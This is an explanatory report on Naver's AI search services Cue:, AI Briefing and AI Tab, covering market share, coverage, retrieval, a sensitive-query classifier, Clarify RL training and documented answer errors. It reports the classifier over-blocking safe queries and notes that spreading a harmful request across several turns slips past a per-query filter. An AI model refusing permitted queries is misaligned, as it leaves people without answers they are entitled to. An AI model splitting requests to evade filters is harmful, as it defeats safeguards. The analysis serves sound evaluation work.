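# Naver's AI search summaries: from Cue: to AI Briefing

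## How Naver moved from Cue: to AI Briefing

Naver is a South Korean internet company that runs the country's largest search engine. In September 2023 it began testing Cue: (the colon is part of the name), an experimental AI search service. In March 2025 it began adding short AI-written summaries, called AI Briefing, to its ordinary search results. Someone who looks up the rules for renewing a driving licence may now find a short answer at the top of the page, with links to its sources. In 2026 Naver added AI Tab, in which users hold a conversation instead of typing separate searches. Naver built all three on HyperCLOVA X, its family of large language models, which are programs that learn to write by training on huge amounts of text.

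### Naver's place in Korean search

Naver started as a search portal and then built places where its users could write. Naver's *AI Case Study Report* describes its expansion into news, Knowledge iN (questions and answers), Blog and Cafe (forums), and later into maps, shopping, payments and web comics, more than 200 services in all. The main results page, which Naver calls integrated search, mixes material from these services with pages from the wider web. Much of what a Korean searcher finds there is therefore user-generated content, meaning posts that ordinary people wrote on Naver's own sites. When Naver launched Cue: in September 2023, it named Knowledge iN, Blog and Cafe among the services through which it had led the Korean market. These services matter even more for AI summaries, which need source text.

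Reported figures for Naver's market share vary because reporters quote different periods from the same source, InternetTrend, a site that analyses web logs (the records of visits that websites keep). In July 2026, the Newsway reporter 유 (2026), in *'AI 검색' 시대에도 네이버는 왜 강해졌나*, gave Naver 64.28% for the first half of the year. Three weeks earlier, Park (2026), in *AI reshapes Korea's search market as Naver surges and Daum plots comeback*, had reported a share above 80%, citing both InternetTrend and Naver.

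| Period | Naver | Google | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 2025 | 61.82% | 30.69% | 유 |
| 1 January to 26 April 2026 | 63.82% | not given | Park |
| "As of" 24 May 2026 | 81.34% | 14.87% | Park |
| 27 April to 17 June 2026 | 66.34% | not given | Park |
| January to June 2026 | 64.28% | 28.37% | 유 |

The 81.34% figure can only cover one day or a few days, since the average for the seven weeks around it was 66.34%. A figure in the low to mid-60s describes Naver's position better.

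InternetTrend credited the gain to AI Tab and AI Briefing, but the evidence for that is thin. Between late April and mid-June, Naver's average share rose by about 2.5 points while only members of its subscription programme could open AI Tab. The half-year figure is also lower than those two averages imply. If InternetTrend weights every day equally, Naver's share must have fallen to about 60% in the last 13 days of June, when AI Tab opened to everyone.

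These figures are all shares of search engine use. The Electronic Times reporter 변 (2026), in *AI 검색 확산에도 포털은 네이버 독주…'교차 검증' 수요가 지켰다*, found that Naver had more than 60% of portal search while Koreans were also taking their questions to ChatGPT, video sites and social media. Naver's share could stay stable even if people used search engines less.

### Retrieval, hallucination and attribution

A language model on its own answers from its training data, which ends at some date and which the user cannot inspect. With retrieval-augmented generation, the service first searches for documents relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Naver drew this contrast between Cue: and chatbots that answer from pretrained data when it launched the service.

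A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its sources. Retrieval makes hallucinations less likely but does not rule them out, because the model can still summarize the documents incorrectly. Suppose an official page sets a three-year renewal period for drivers over 75, and the summary gives three years for all drivers. The summary would be wrong even though the search found the right page. Naver listed hallucination among the problems it meant to work on during the Cue: beta.

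Source attribution means showing which documents an answer draws on, with links to them. It lets readers check the answer and may bring visitors to the people who wrote the documents. A link doesn't prove that the linked page supports the sentence beside it, so someone has to read the page to check.

### Cue:, 2023 to 2026

Naver launched Cue: as a closed beta for desktop computers at 10 a.m. on 20 September 2023. Users had to sign up on a dedicated page with a Naver ID and wait for approval. Cue: was for search, unlike Clova X, a chatbot for writing and other office work that Naver had released a month earlier.

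Naver designed Cue: for questions too long for a keyword search. One example was a request for plants that suit a beginner in a studio apartment, with care instructions. A keyword search would take two steps, one to find suitable plants and another to learn how to look after them. Cue: planned the searches, ran them one after another and wrote a single answer. It displayed the process on screen as a sequence of search, response, reference information and a follow-up question. Naver argued that these visible steps made the answers more credible. They usefully showed how Cue: had approached a question, but a sensible search plan can still produce a wrong answer.

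Cue: also connected to Naver's shops and booking services. In another launch example, a user asks how to make zucchini pancakes for the Chuseok holiday and where to buy the ingredients. Cue: gives the recipe and a link to Naver's grocery delivery.

On 30 November 2023, Naver announced that it had added Cue: to integrated search, still only for beta users on desktop. When they typed a long conversational question, an answer appeared at the top of the ordinary results. Naver's example was a search for a restaurant in Seongsu-dong, a Seoul neighbourhood, with parking and a table to reserve for Christmas. Beta users could also pick a suggested question at the end of the autocomplete list and choose to see Cue:'s answer. Naver planned a mobile version for 2024.

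By the end of 2023, Naver was already showing an AI answer above its normal results, where AI Briefing would later appear, but only to people who had applied. Cue: never became the main product. Naver closed it along with Clova X in April 2026 and, as The Korea Times' *Naver winds down services to bolster AI, commerce businesses* reported, used the technology and experience from both in AI Briefing and AI Tab.

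### AI Briefing and its four formats

On 27 March 2025, Naver made AI Briefing available to all users on desktop and mobile. Naver stressed in its announcement that nobody would need a separate subscription and that the summaries would come through the normal search bar.

Cue: users chose to consult an AI service and usually typed a full question to suit it. With AI Briefing, Naver decides for each query whether to show a summary, so a person who types two words expecting a list of pages may get a paragraph first. Cue: also laid out its search steps, while AI Briefing presents the finished summary with the creator and the original source.

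Naver launched AI Briefing in four formats, which differ in where they appear and what they summarise.

The official or multi-source format is what most people would recognise as an AI search summary. It appears at the top of the results for queries that have a definite answer or require reading several sources. For "driver's license renewal requirements", it summarises government or other public websites and links to the relevant pages. No public authority explains the "Chill guy" meme, so for that query it combines several sources, drawing on Naver's own blogs, forums and short videos. The topics covered at launch also included film endings and dream interpretation. Suggested follow-up questions appear below the summary.

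Short-form AI Briefing summarises recommended short videos and points viewers to the originals. Naver gave topics for this format rather than exact queries. A search on a sports topic, for instance, may bring up highlight clips.

The place format began with Japanese destinations such as Osaka and Kyoto. A search for "Kyoto travel" shows tabs on themes such as local food and bookable hotels. Naver's software assembles these tabs from what people often search for and write about.

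Naver started slightly earlier with shopping, adding an "AI Shopping Guide" to its Naver Plus Store app on 12 March 2025. The guide condenses search results into product features and buying tips for shoppers who have not yet settled on a specification. It should help someone who types only "laptop", for example.

In integrated search, Naver places only the informational summaries at the top of the page. The short-video, place and shopping formats appear among the results as prompts to explore. The informational summaries therefore have the most influence on what a user reads first, and a mistake in them would matter most.

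On 30 April 2026, Naver ended "Related Searches", a feature at the top of integrated search that suggested further search terms. BizHanKook's *Naver Ends 'Related Searches' Service… Search Focus Shifts to AI* linked the decision to the company's turn towards AI.

### Coverage and use

Naver uses "coverage" to mean the share of searches for which an AI Briefing appears. Coverage grew quickly through 2025. In June, The Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Add 'AI' Tab for Instant Conversations with AI in Search* reported that exposure had tripled since launch. On the 8 August earnings call, chief executive Choi Soo-yeon put coverage at 8%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Expand 'AI Briefing' to 20% of Searches This Year*. On the next call, in November, Choi said it had reached 15% of integrated search queries by the end of September, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver*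 (2025).

The Korea Times' *Naver's AI-powered search surpasses 20% milestone* reported that coverage passed Choi's year-end target of 20% in December. (The article dates AI Briefing's launch to June 2025, but Naver's announcement gives 27 March.) Much of the autumn's growth came from new subjects. Naver added health and public services in October, finance and economics in November, and entertainment in December.

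In February 2026, Digital Today still gave AI Briefing's coverage as "up to 20 percent" and reported a plan to roughly double it by the end of the year. This matches the target of about 40% of queries that Park reported in June. *네이버 "2조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯물류 자회사 설립, 배송 경쟁력 강화"* (정, 2026), iNews24's account of the 12 November 2026 earnings call, covers deliveries, data centres and a planned agent app but gives no figure for AI Briefing. The latest measured value is therefore about 20%, and it is not yet known whether Naver will reach 40% by the end of December.

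Coverage measures how often Naver shows a summary, not how often people read one, how often the summary is right, or how many users see one. Anyone who makes a few dozen searches a month is likely to see one eventually, although Digital Today took 20% coverage to mean that one user in five receives results through AI Briefing.

The user numbers support this. Choi gave 30 million monthly users in August 2025, when coverage was 8%, and more than 30 million in November. In June 2026, *네이버, AI 검색 요약 'AI 브리핑'에 광고⋯7월 중하순부터* (정, 2026), an article about Naver's plan to put adverts into the summaries from 21 July, still gave the figure as 30 million. Coverage had more than doubled by then, but the user count had hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that Naver counts anyone it has shown a summary as a user. Naver put its total user base at 40 million when it launched AI Briefing, so by the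 summer of 2025 most of the people it could reach would already have seen a summary. The 30 million figure is therefore good evidence of how many people see the summaries, but poor evidence of how many want them.

Naver also publishes figures on how people search, and these come closer to showing a change in behaviour. According to Digital Today's report on the April 2026 earnings call, long queries had grown more than 2.5-fold in the year to March, and clicks on AI Briefing's follow-up questions had risen more than tenfold since shortly after launch.

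Most of the tenfold rise in clicks may reflect the larger number of summaries shown. If exposure had tripled by June 2025 and coverage was 8% in August, coverage must have started below 3%, assuming it did not fall over the summer. An increase from there to 20% would multiply clicks about sevenfold even if each summary drew no more clicks than before. The click-through rate is a better sign of interest, and for these follow-up questions it was more than 2.5 times that of Naver's general search recommendations.

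### AI Tab

With AI Tab, Naver returned to a service that people choose to open. The beta began on 27 April 2026 for members of Naver Plus, the company's subscription programme, as The Asia Business Daily's *Find the Information You Want Through AI Conversation* reported. Naver announced the full release on 26 June. ZDNet Korea's *네이버 검색창, 대화형 검색 'AI탭'으로 개편* (박, 2026) reported that all users could open AI Tab from a button in the search bar and, from July, from a box below an AI Briefing. Users can thus go from a summary that appears automatically to a conversation. AI Tab also helps with purchases and reservations, as Cue: had set out to do.

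Its user figures mix two measures: cumulative users, who have tried the service at least once, and monthly active users, who used it in a given month. Financial News (2026) reported 3 million monthly active users within a month of the beta's launch, while Edaily called the same 3 million cumulative. Both can be right, because the two counts are identical in a service's first month. After that, the cumulative count can exceed the monthly one. The 4 million that 박 reported in late June is a cumulative count over about two months of beta, so the number active in any one month may have been lower.

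AI Tab then jumped to more than 10 million monthly active users by early August, Choi said on the August earnings call, according to Lee (2026), *Naver's AI Tab Surpasses 10 Million Users*. (Choi dated the full launch to 25 June, a day before Naver's announcement.) Most of the increase presumably came from opening the service to everyone and putting its button in the country's busiest search bar. Choi also said that the weekly return rate had more than doubled since early testing, but Lee's report does not give the rate itself, so it is unclear how many of those people came back.

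The most recent numbers have the same gap, because Naver gave only growth rates, with no new total to compare with the 10 million of August. *네이버 대화형 검색 'AI탭' 찾는 이용자 늘어⋯음성으로 질문·요청도 가능* (정, 2026) reports that about 30% more users entered AI Tab directly from Naver's front page in November 2026 than in October, and that the proportion who continued a conversation for two or more turns was 45% higher than just after launch.

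## How a question becomes an answer

The fullest public account of how any of these services works is about Cue:. In *Taxonomy and Analysis of Sensitive User Queries in Generative AI Search System*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built and ran at Naver. Most of the paper is about the system's filter for sensitive queries, but it also outlines the other components. Naver has published much less about how AI Briefing and AI Tab work.

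### One query through Cue:

Before Cue: searched for anything, a classifier (a program that sorts its input into categories) checked whether the query was sensitive. The question from Naver's launch example, about beginner's plants for a studio apartment, should pass. If the classifier flagged it by mistake, the user would get a guarded reply or none. Cue: would answer a harmful question like any other if the classifier missed it.

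Next, the language model drew up a search plan, which NAVER described as covering suitable plants and then their care. Many studios have windows on only one side, so if the plan includes no search about shade, the answer may recommend plants that need more sun than the room gets.

Naver's search engine then fetched web pages for the keywords in the plan. It matched pages by meaning as well as by exact words, but it could still miss a good page or rank a poor one highly. An "evidence selector" then picked the results likely to contain an answer, though such pages can still be wrong or self-serving. For example, a garden shop's list of ten easy houseplants fits the question even if the shop wrote it to clear its stock.

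The model summarised the chosen documents. Even when retrieval had worked well, it could mix up their contents, for example by giving a cactus the watering schedule of a fern. NAVER's *AI Case Study Report* describes Talk Talk AI FAQ, a tool that answers shoppers' questions for online sellers. The tool receives the product page along with the question, so it has little searching to do. Yet a coffee seller, whose customers mostly ask about roasting dates, found that it sometimes gave them wrong figures.

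A factual consistency check came next. Jo and colleagues write that it ensures reliable results, but they don't explain how it works or report how often it caught an error. Such checks usually compare the draft answer with its source documents. That could catch the cactus mistake, but not a mistake in the documents themselves, because the answer would then match its source.

Finally, Cue: displayed the answer, with a link to the full search results. Omissions early in this process were hard to fix later, because the summary could not use a page that the search had missed.

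### The sensitive-query filter

Readers may take a generated answer for Naver's own view, whereas a search engine can list pages on almost any subject without seeming to agree with them. Jo and colleagues therefore defined sensitivity broadly, to include both harmful queries and queries whose answers could have social, economic or political consequences. They started from the usage policies of OpenAI, Google and Meta and from earlier safety research, some of it Korean, and arrived at 12 categories in three groups. The last column of the table gives each category's share of the queries that the classifier flagged in Cue:'s first 70 days.

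| Group | Category | Typical content | Share of flagged queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | Felony crimes | Preparing or promoting serious crime | 9.9% |
| Legal | Age-restricted content | Sexual or other adult material | 4.9% |
| Legal | Privacy | A person's home address or private number | 1.9% |
| Legal | Minor copyright infringement | Where to watch paid films for free | 4.3% |
| Ethical | Discrimination | Hostility to a group, or demeaning comparisons | 36.1% |
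| Ethical | Suicide and self-harm | Intent, or requests for detailed guidance | 1.6% |
| Ethical | Profanity | Insults, or requests to produce them | 2.4% |
| Ethical | Personification of the system | Asking Cue: to act as a girlfriend | 12.2% |
| Service | High-stakes domains | Medical and legal questions | under 0.1% |
| Service | Future prediction | Share prices, the outcome of an event | 7.9% |
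| Service | Controversial factuality | Facts on which national or other loyalties divide people | 17.8% |
| Service | Error-inducing | When Samsung launched the latest iPhone | 1.1% |

The iPhone question has a false premise, since Apple makes the iPhone. A language model may answer as if the premise were true and give a date.

The classifier runs on HyperCLOVA X, which turns a query into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Jo and colleagues added one linear layer that scores the query for each of 13 classes (the 12 categories plus "safe"). To compute a score, the layer multiplies each number in the list by a weight specific to that class, adds up the results, and adds a constant for the class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Cue: placed this label in front of the query when it generated a response, so the label also steered the answer.

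The team trained only the weights in this last layer and left the rest of HyperCLOVA X unchanged. This made sense because they had 6,761 labelled examples, far too few to teach a model Korean but perhaps enough to sort meanings it already represents. Some of the examples came from public Korean data and others from Naver's own annotators, who were full-time linguists. To limit distress, each annotator labelled at most 50 examples a day.

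A query can get only one label, even when it fits two. A search for free pornography, for example, involves both adult material and copyright infringement.

Hand-written rules corrected the classifier's mistakes. Each rule was a text pattern that matched certain sentences. A whitelist let through harmless queries that the classifier kept blocking, and a blacklist blocked harmful ones that it kept missing. Naver could add a rule without retraining the model, but such a rule covers only the wordings its writer thought of. Naver later put the rules into the training data for new versions of the model.

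### How often the filter was wrong

Jo and colleagues held back 300 examples for testing. The classifier was right on 87% of them overall and assigned categories with 85.3% accuracy. It passed 157 of the 175 safe queries and wrongly stopped the other 18, or about 10%.

In daily use the classifier flagged only 3–4% of all queries, so it must have stopped a smaller share of safe queries than the 10% it stopped in the test. The safe queries in the test were presumably closer to the borderline than ordinary searches are, and the hand-written rules may have let other safe queries through.

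A second check used real traffic. Each day the team sampled about 50 queries that the classifier had flagged and asked labellers to judge them. Of 3,692 flagged queries, the labellers judged 2,201 harmful and 745 safe (589 clearly and 156 apparently), and could not decide on 746. Precision is the share of flagged queries that really were harmful. Jo and colleagues left out the undecided cases:

2,201 / (2,201 + 745) = 2,201 / 2,946 = 74.7%

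If none of the undecided cases were harmful, precision would be 59.6% (2,201 / 3,692), and if all of them were, it would be 79.8%. So between about one in five and two in five of the flagged queries were harmless. Precision rose from 67.4% at the start of the service to 75.2% in the latest test, as Naver added rules and updated the model.

The classifier flagged only 3–4% of queries, so over-blocking affected roughly one query in a hundred. This is a minor problem for most users, but it affects people who ask about sensitive subjects for good reasons.

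The sample cannot show how many harmful queries got through, because it contained only queries that the classifier had flagged. Suppose users send 10,000 queries and the classifier flags 350, of which about 260 are harmful. If 1% of the 9,650 that pass are harmful, the classifier has missed about 97, more than a quarter of all the harmful queries. If only 0.1% are harmful, it has missed about ten. The precision would be 74.7% in both cases. To estimate how many harmful queries the classifier missed, Naver would have had to label a random sample of the queries that passed.

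Naver preferred to block too many queries rather than too few. It told users why it had blocked a query and let them report mistakes, but users who get an answer to a harmful question have little reason to report it.

### Seventy days of queries

The figures in the table come from every query beta users sent in the first 70 days, roughly 20 September to the end of November 2023. Men outnumbered women by 2.6 to 1, and about two-thirds of users were in their twenties or thirties. Naver's ordinary search audience is much broader, so the percentages may not carry over to AI Briefing.

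They are also the classifier's own labels, so they include its errors. Discrimination and controversial factuality together make up more than half of the flagged queries. The most common nouns in the discrimination category were the Korean words for "male", "female", "reason", "friend" and "problem", which could just as easily come from harmless questions about relationships. Jo and colleagues report precision only for all categories together, so it is unclear how many of the queries labelled as discrimination were harmless.

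The mix of flagged queries changed with the news. Queries in the discrimination, prediction and controversial factuality categories rose after the war between Israel and Hamas began, and crime queries rose when the press reported drug allegations against Korean celebrities. Suicide and self-harm queries averaged 1.6% of flagged queries but reached 17.2% on one day. Hand-written rules don't work well for sudden changes like these, because a new scandal brings names and phrases that no rule covers yet. Jo and colleagues recommend watching the news and adding blocked terms quickly.

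The figure for high-stakes domains is strangely low. Less than 0.1% of 3–4% is at most four queries in 100,000, and people surely ask medical and legal questions far more often than that. The common nouns in this category included "school parent", "civil complaint" and "ticket", none of them medical. The classifier had most likely barely learned the category and treated nearly all health questions as ordinary ones. If so, it rarely prompted the disclaimers that Jo and colleagues consider crucial in medicine and law.

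Their analysis also treats each query on its own. A user could ask why fentanyl is dangerous, then whether it needs a prescription, then how to get "one" without it. The last question reveals little unless the filter also considers the earlier ones. This was a limited problem in a search service where most people ask once, but it would be larger in a conversational service such as AI Tab.

### From one model to many

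Naver reused Cue:'s technology in AI Briefing, so AI Briefing probably also retrieves documents, selects among them and summarises them, in roughly that order. Naver's public descriptions don't specify whether AI Briefing kept the 12-category filter or the factual consistency check. AI Briefing also needs an extra step to decide whether to show a summary.

In June 2025, the year it launched AI Briefing, Naver announced that it would develop separate language models for analysing queries, summarising, and extracting usable text and structure from pages (NAVER, 2025). By May 2026, according to Digital Today, it was using about ten "product-native" models across AI Briefing, AI Tab and its shopping assistant. Naver trains these models for its own services, using data that tracks users from a search through reading to a purchase or booking. Other software chooses the most suitable model for each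 type of query. Specialised models are cheaper to run and easier to improve one at a time, but a query sent to the wrong model may get a worse answer than a single general model would have given.

Naver also enlarged the vector index it uses for retrieval. The Korea Times reported that the index grew by 300% in 2025, which would make it four times its earlier size. A vector index stores each text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The search engine converts the query in the same way and looks for the closest matches, so it can find a page about "low-light houseplants" for someone who typed "plants for a dark room". Naver acknowledges in its case study report that this method selects whatever seems most relevant and does not guarantee accuracy. A larger index gives the search more pages to find, both good and bad.

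AI Tab divides the work further. Lee (2026), in *If You Don't Know, Just Ask*, reports from a Naver technology briefing on 2 July that separate small models classify the question, summarise the conversation so far, call tools (other services, such as a booking system) and write the response. If a user asks for a restaurant for a company dinner in Jeongja-dong with good parking and a free table that evening, AI Tab first finds candidates through integrated search and Naver's place search. It then checks reviews for comments on parking and the reservation system for free tables. The reservation data is current, but the parking information depends on reviewers' memories and may be years old.

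At the same briefing, Naver said that the small models had cut the running costs of some components to as little as a third. The wait for a first answer fell from 20–30 seconds to about 10, according to *네이버 "대화형 검색 'AI탭' 누구나 써도 척척⋯답변까지 평균 10초"* (정, 2026).

주 (2026), in *AI탭 꺼낸 네이버, '실행형 AI 검색' 본격화..."다음은 멀티모달"*, describes AI Tab's new model as a lightweight one based on HyperCLOVA X and trained on documents that Naver filtered by quality. On Naver's own benchmark, where 100 is the average for models of the same class worldwide, it scored 108 at tasks such as searching, buying and booking. Lee also reports scores of 104 for basic skills such as following instructions and 97 for specialised ones such as doctoral-level science. These scores suggest that Naver got the specialisation it wanted, but they don't measure how often AI Tab's answers are correct.

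### Clarify RL and the 30-point claim

Naver trained this model with a method it calls Clarify RL. In reinforcement learning (RL), a scoring system rewards some of a model's responses, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. If only correct answers earn a reward, guessing is always better than saying "I don't know", because a guess is sometimes right. On questions the model cannot answer, Clarify RL rewards it only for asking the user something back. According to Naver, its previous model tended to give a plausible answer to ambiguous questions. If someone asks the new model how long a renewal takes without saying what they want to renew, it should ask whether they mean a passport or a driving licence.

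If Naver treats too many questions as unanswerable in training, the model will ask follow-up questions when it could have answered, and users will have to do extra work to get simple facts.

Naver reported that hallucination fell by up to 30 percentage points. According to 정, this figure compares AI Tab's specialised model with the existing HyperCLOVA X on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. It is the largest reduction Naver found, and the typical one may be smaller.

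Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain how the benchmark works. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, each with one short, exact answer. Models get no search results and no tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then:

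incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it can fall a long way even if the model answers no more questions correctly. A model that gets 200 of 1,000 questions right, answers 640 wrongly and declines 160 has a hallucination rate of 640/800, or 80%. If it learns to decline 240 of the questions it used to get wrong, the rate drops to 400/800, or 50%, with the same number of correct answers.

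The benchmark counts a request for more context as "not attempted", and Clarify RL trains the model to make similar requests. But the benchmark's questions are meant to be unambiguous, so a model that asks for clarification there usually lacks the knowledge to answer.

Results for other models show that one model can answer more questions correctly than another and still have a higher hallucination rate. In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%. On the current ranking by Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, at 1%. It is a very small model that presumably declines to answer almost all the questions it can't answer correctly.

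It is still useful for a model to make fewer confident guesses. Jackson and colleagues argue that models which recognise the limits of their knowledge may be particularly suited to working with search tools, because they use a tool when they need one. In AI Tab, such a model should also be less likely to invent an answer when a search finds nothing. But the test includes no documents, so it cannot show whether AI Tab correctly summarises the pages it finds, which is what it does most of the time.

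The 30-point figure also applies only to AI Tab. AI Briefing isn't conversational, so it can't prompt users to clarify what they meant. When a query is too vague to answer, the nearest equivalent to a clarifying question would be to show no summary.

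## How reliable the summaries are

Naver bases its case for AI Briefing more on the sources than on the model. The summaries draw on search results, and each one appears with the creator's name and the original source, which Naver said at launch would allow "easy verification". For questions about official matters such as licence renewal, those sources are public websites.

The Asia Business Daily's *Naver vs Google, Battling with 'AI Search'* describes a reporter's test of the service in its first week. The reporter found links at the ends of sentences, which are more useful than a list of sources at the bottom because readers know which page to open for which claim. Many of the links led to government sites, encyclopedias and large news outlets, but Naver cited blog posts for how to tie a necktie and what a dream about pigs means.

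### Who approves the sources

Naver promised more reliable sources for subjects where mistakes can do serious harm. In June 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *When You Search on Naver, AI Answers* gave the example of someone asking whether they can draw unemployment benefit while working part-time, which AI Briefing would answer from government agencies' documents. When Naver extended the summaries to health and public services that October, The Korea Times described the sources as "trusted and approved institutions". The newspaper mentioned no such approval for finance, which was added in November, but it did report that Naver had changed its search algorithms to favour authoritative sources.

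It is unclear which institutions count or who approves them. Naver may decide alone, or ministries may be involved. Which institutions count matters in health, where "approved" could mean only public agencies or also include private hospitals that sell treatments.

In 2023 Naver signed an agreement with the state health insurer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver and National Health Insurance Service Join Hands*. The same newspaper's *Naver Launches First Public Information Specialized Search in Collaboration with Sejong City* reports that Naver built a search service for public information with the city and planned to extend the arrangement to other local governments and public institutions. Both projects are older than AI Briefing, so they show how Naver might obtain official material but not whose material it uses now.

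By June 2026 Naver was presenting reliability as its advantage over rivals. 주 (2026), in *'검색 엔진' 아닌 '답변 엔진' 전쟁... 네이버·다음, 7월에 확 바뀐다*, quotes a Naver official who said that the company verifies authoritative, expert information. The article also reports that Naver separates AI-generated content from human writing when it chooses what to show. If Naver can tell the two apart, its summaries should be less likely to repeat and cite something another AI model made up.

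Naver takes a similar approach to AI Tab. Lee reported that in July 2026 it planned a health agent that would use "verified sources such as academic papers and conferences". Those are expert sources, but researchers often present preliminary results at conferences. Naver also said it had no plans for adverts in AI Tab because users' trust mattered more, although it was about to introduce them in AI Briefing.

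### Naver's fact checker

Naver has also built software that checks a draft answer before anyone sees it. Naver's *Creating more truthful AI* (2025) describes three steps. A "fact extractor" picks out the factual statements in the draft and turns them into questions. An "auto-verifier" then searches the web for each answer. The verifier accepts a statement only if it can link the statement to a credible source, judges it true, and can cite evidence for it. If it finds no support, it marks the statement false. Finally, a "re-writer" corrects the draft.

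In Naver's example, a user asks whether the company has a data centre at its training facility. The draft answer is "no", with the added claim that Naver's first data centre is in Seoul. The checker corrects the location to Chuncheon. This improves the answer, but neither of the two questions in the example tests whether the "no" is correct, which is what the user asked.

Naver has used the checker for AI answers on Knowledge iN since December 2024. The checker's description doesn't mention AI Briefing, which launched two months later. The checker might not have prevented AI Briefing's first well-documented mistake, because the source was a government regulator.

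### The short-selling answer

In short selling, an investor sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. South Korea lifted its suspension of the practice on 31 March 2025, four days after AI Briefing's launch. The next morning, the reporter from The Asia Business Daily searched Naver for the resumption date. AI Briefing returned an answer that the timing and scope were still undecided, citing a February 2024 press release from the Financial Services Commission, Korea's financial regulator.

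The answer was wrong because AI Briefing relied on a press release that was more than a year old. The release was about as authoritative a source as there is on the subject, and it was presumably accurate when the commission issued it. Nothing in the article suggests that AI Briefing misreported it.

Google gave the right answer, 31 March, for the same search. It used a snippet, which copies a passage from a web page, rather than AI Overview, its equivalent of AI Briefing. To answer correctly, Naver's software needed to detect that the answer changes over time and look for the newest page.

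A list of approved institutions would not have prevented this error, because any such list for finance would include the regulator. Preferring official sources could even make such errors more common, since public agencies tend to leave old announcements online.

Naver has dealt with freshness more directly in stock market news. Its payment service, Naver Pay, began testing a three-line summary of that news that updates every hour on weekdays, according to The Korea Times. Hourly updates work for a market with fixed trading hours but are much harder to provide for every rule, deadline and benefit that people search for.

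### The Dokdo answer

Dokdo is a group of small islands that South Korea controls and Japan claims under the name Takeshima. On 30 October 2025, Seo Kyung-duk, a professor at Sungshin Women's University, publicised an AI Briefing answer to the Naver search "Japanese territory" that listed Dokdo as part of Japan, along with the Senkaku Islands and the Northern Territories. The answer's source was the website of Japan's Foreign Ministry. Shin (2025), in *Naver AI Labels Dokdo as Japanese Territory?*, adds that the answer mentioned a current territorial dispute with South Korea.

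AI Briefing presented one side's position as fact by relying on the ministry, which is a bad source for who owns the islands. The same page is a good source for what Japan claims, so AI Briefing could have correctly written "Japan's government claims Dokdo".

The other two island groups are also in dispute, one with China and the other with Russia. The page was therefore probably about Japan's territorial disputes rather than its territory in general, and it would have closely matched the words "Japanese territory". Cue:'s filter had a category for facts that people dispute along national lines, but either AI Briefing had no such filter or its filter did not catch this query.

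Naver corrected the answer. A representative told The Asia Business Daily (*Searching for "Japanese Territory" on Naver Shows Dokdo*) that the company had acted as soon as it learned of the problem and would work to base summaries on search results "more appropriate to the query". So Naver attributed the error to the pages used for the summary. It did not say what it had changed, or whether it had looked at similar questions about other disputed places.

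### Cue: against its rivals in 2023

The closest thing to a documented case of a Naver summary departing from its sources predates AI Briefing. In September 2023, The Asia Business Daily's *More Delicate than Bard but Not Smarter* compared Cue: with Google's chatbot Bard and with ChatGPT on a handful of questions. Asked when Japan had begun to discharge contaminated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, Bard answered 1:03 p.m. on 24 August. Cue: replied that Japan was still adjusting plans for a discharge around August, although its listed sources included material about the discharge itself.

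Even this case is ambiguous, because Cue: may have correctly summarised an older article on the list that described the plans and left out the newer one.

Cue: did better on local questions. The reporter asked for a restaurant in Mullae-dong, a Seoul neighbourhood, that served weekend brunch, had a terrace and allowed children. Cue: found three places. Some of Bard's suggestions were in Icheon, a different city, and ChatGPT recommended restaurants that did not exist.

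Cue: also explained a sentence in Busan dialect that Bard garbled. The sentence asks whether someone has eaten at the Dunkin' Donuts in Gwangalli, and Cue: placed the shop near Haeundae Beach. Gwangalli is a different beach, but the reporter counted the answer as accurate, so an informal test like this can miss errors.

### What a link helps a reader catch

A link can also fail to support the sentence beside it, even when the sentence is true. No case from Naver has become well known, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because newspapers rarely report a bad citation under a correct answer. Such citations were common in other services. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), a study of AI search, cites a 2023 audit of four generative search engines that found citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements.

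AI answers with bad sourcing aren't always wrong. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists grade more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 31% of the answers had significant sourcing problems and 20% had significant factual errors, so at least 11% had a significant sourcing problem without a significant factual error. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to such failures, also treats outdated information and unfaithfulness to sources as separate problems.

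| Failure | Naver case | What the reader has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source is out of date | AI Briefing on short selling, 2025 | Open the page and look for its date |
| The source is unreliable on this question | AI Briefing on Dokdo, 2025 | Notice who published it |
| The summary departs from its source | Possibly Cue: on the water discharge, 2023 | Read the page and compare |
| The link does not support the claim | None known | Read the page, then look for another source |

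A visible link helps most when the publisher's name is enough to raise doubts. Korean readers could doubt the Dokdo answer as soon as they saw that it came from Japan's Foreign Ministry. The error in the short-selling answer was harder to notice, because the regulator's name would have reassured most people. Someone who opened the press release could have seen that it was old, but would still have needed another search to find out when trading resumed.

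Links are also more useful to readers who already suspect a mistake. The people who most need a summary are those who know little about the subject, and they are the least likely to notice an error in it.

### How often AI Briefing is wrong

Two documented errors are almost no evidence of how often AI Briefing is wrong. Naver processes hundreds of millions of searches a day, according to Lee. Even with 100 million searches, 20% coverage would mean 20 million summaries a day. Of those, 20,000 would be wrong if 99.9% were correct, and a million would be wrong if 95% were correct. Either rate could easily produce the two cases reported in the press.

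The known cases are also atypical. A reporter found the short-selling error while testing a new service. An internet user tipped off Seo about the Dokdo error, which touched on one of the most sensitive subjects in Korean politics. A wrong opening time or a slightly wrong tax deadline would probably not get the same attention.

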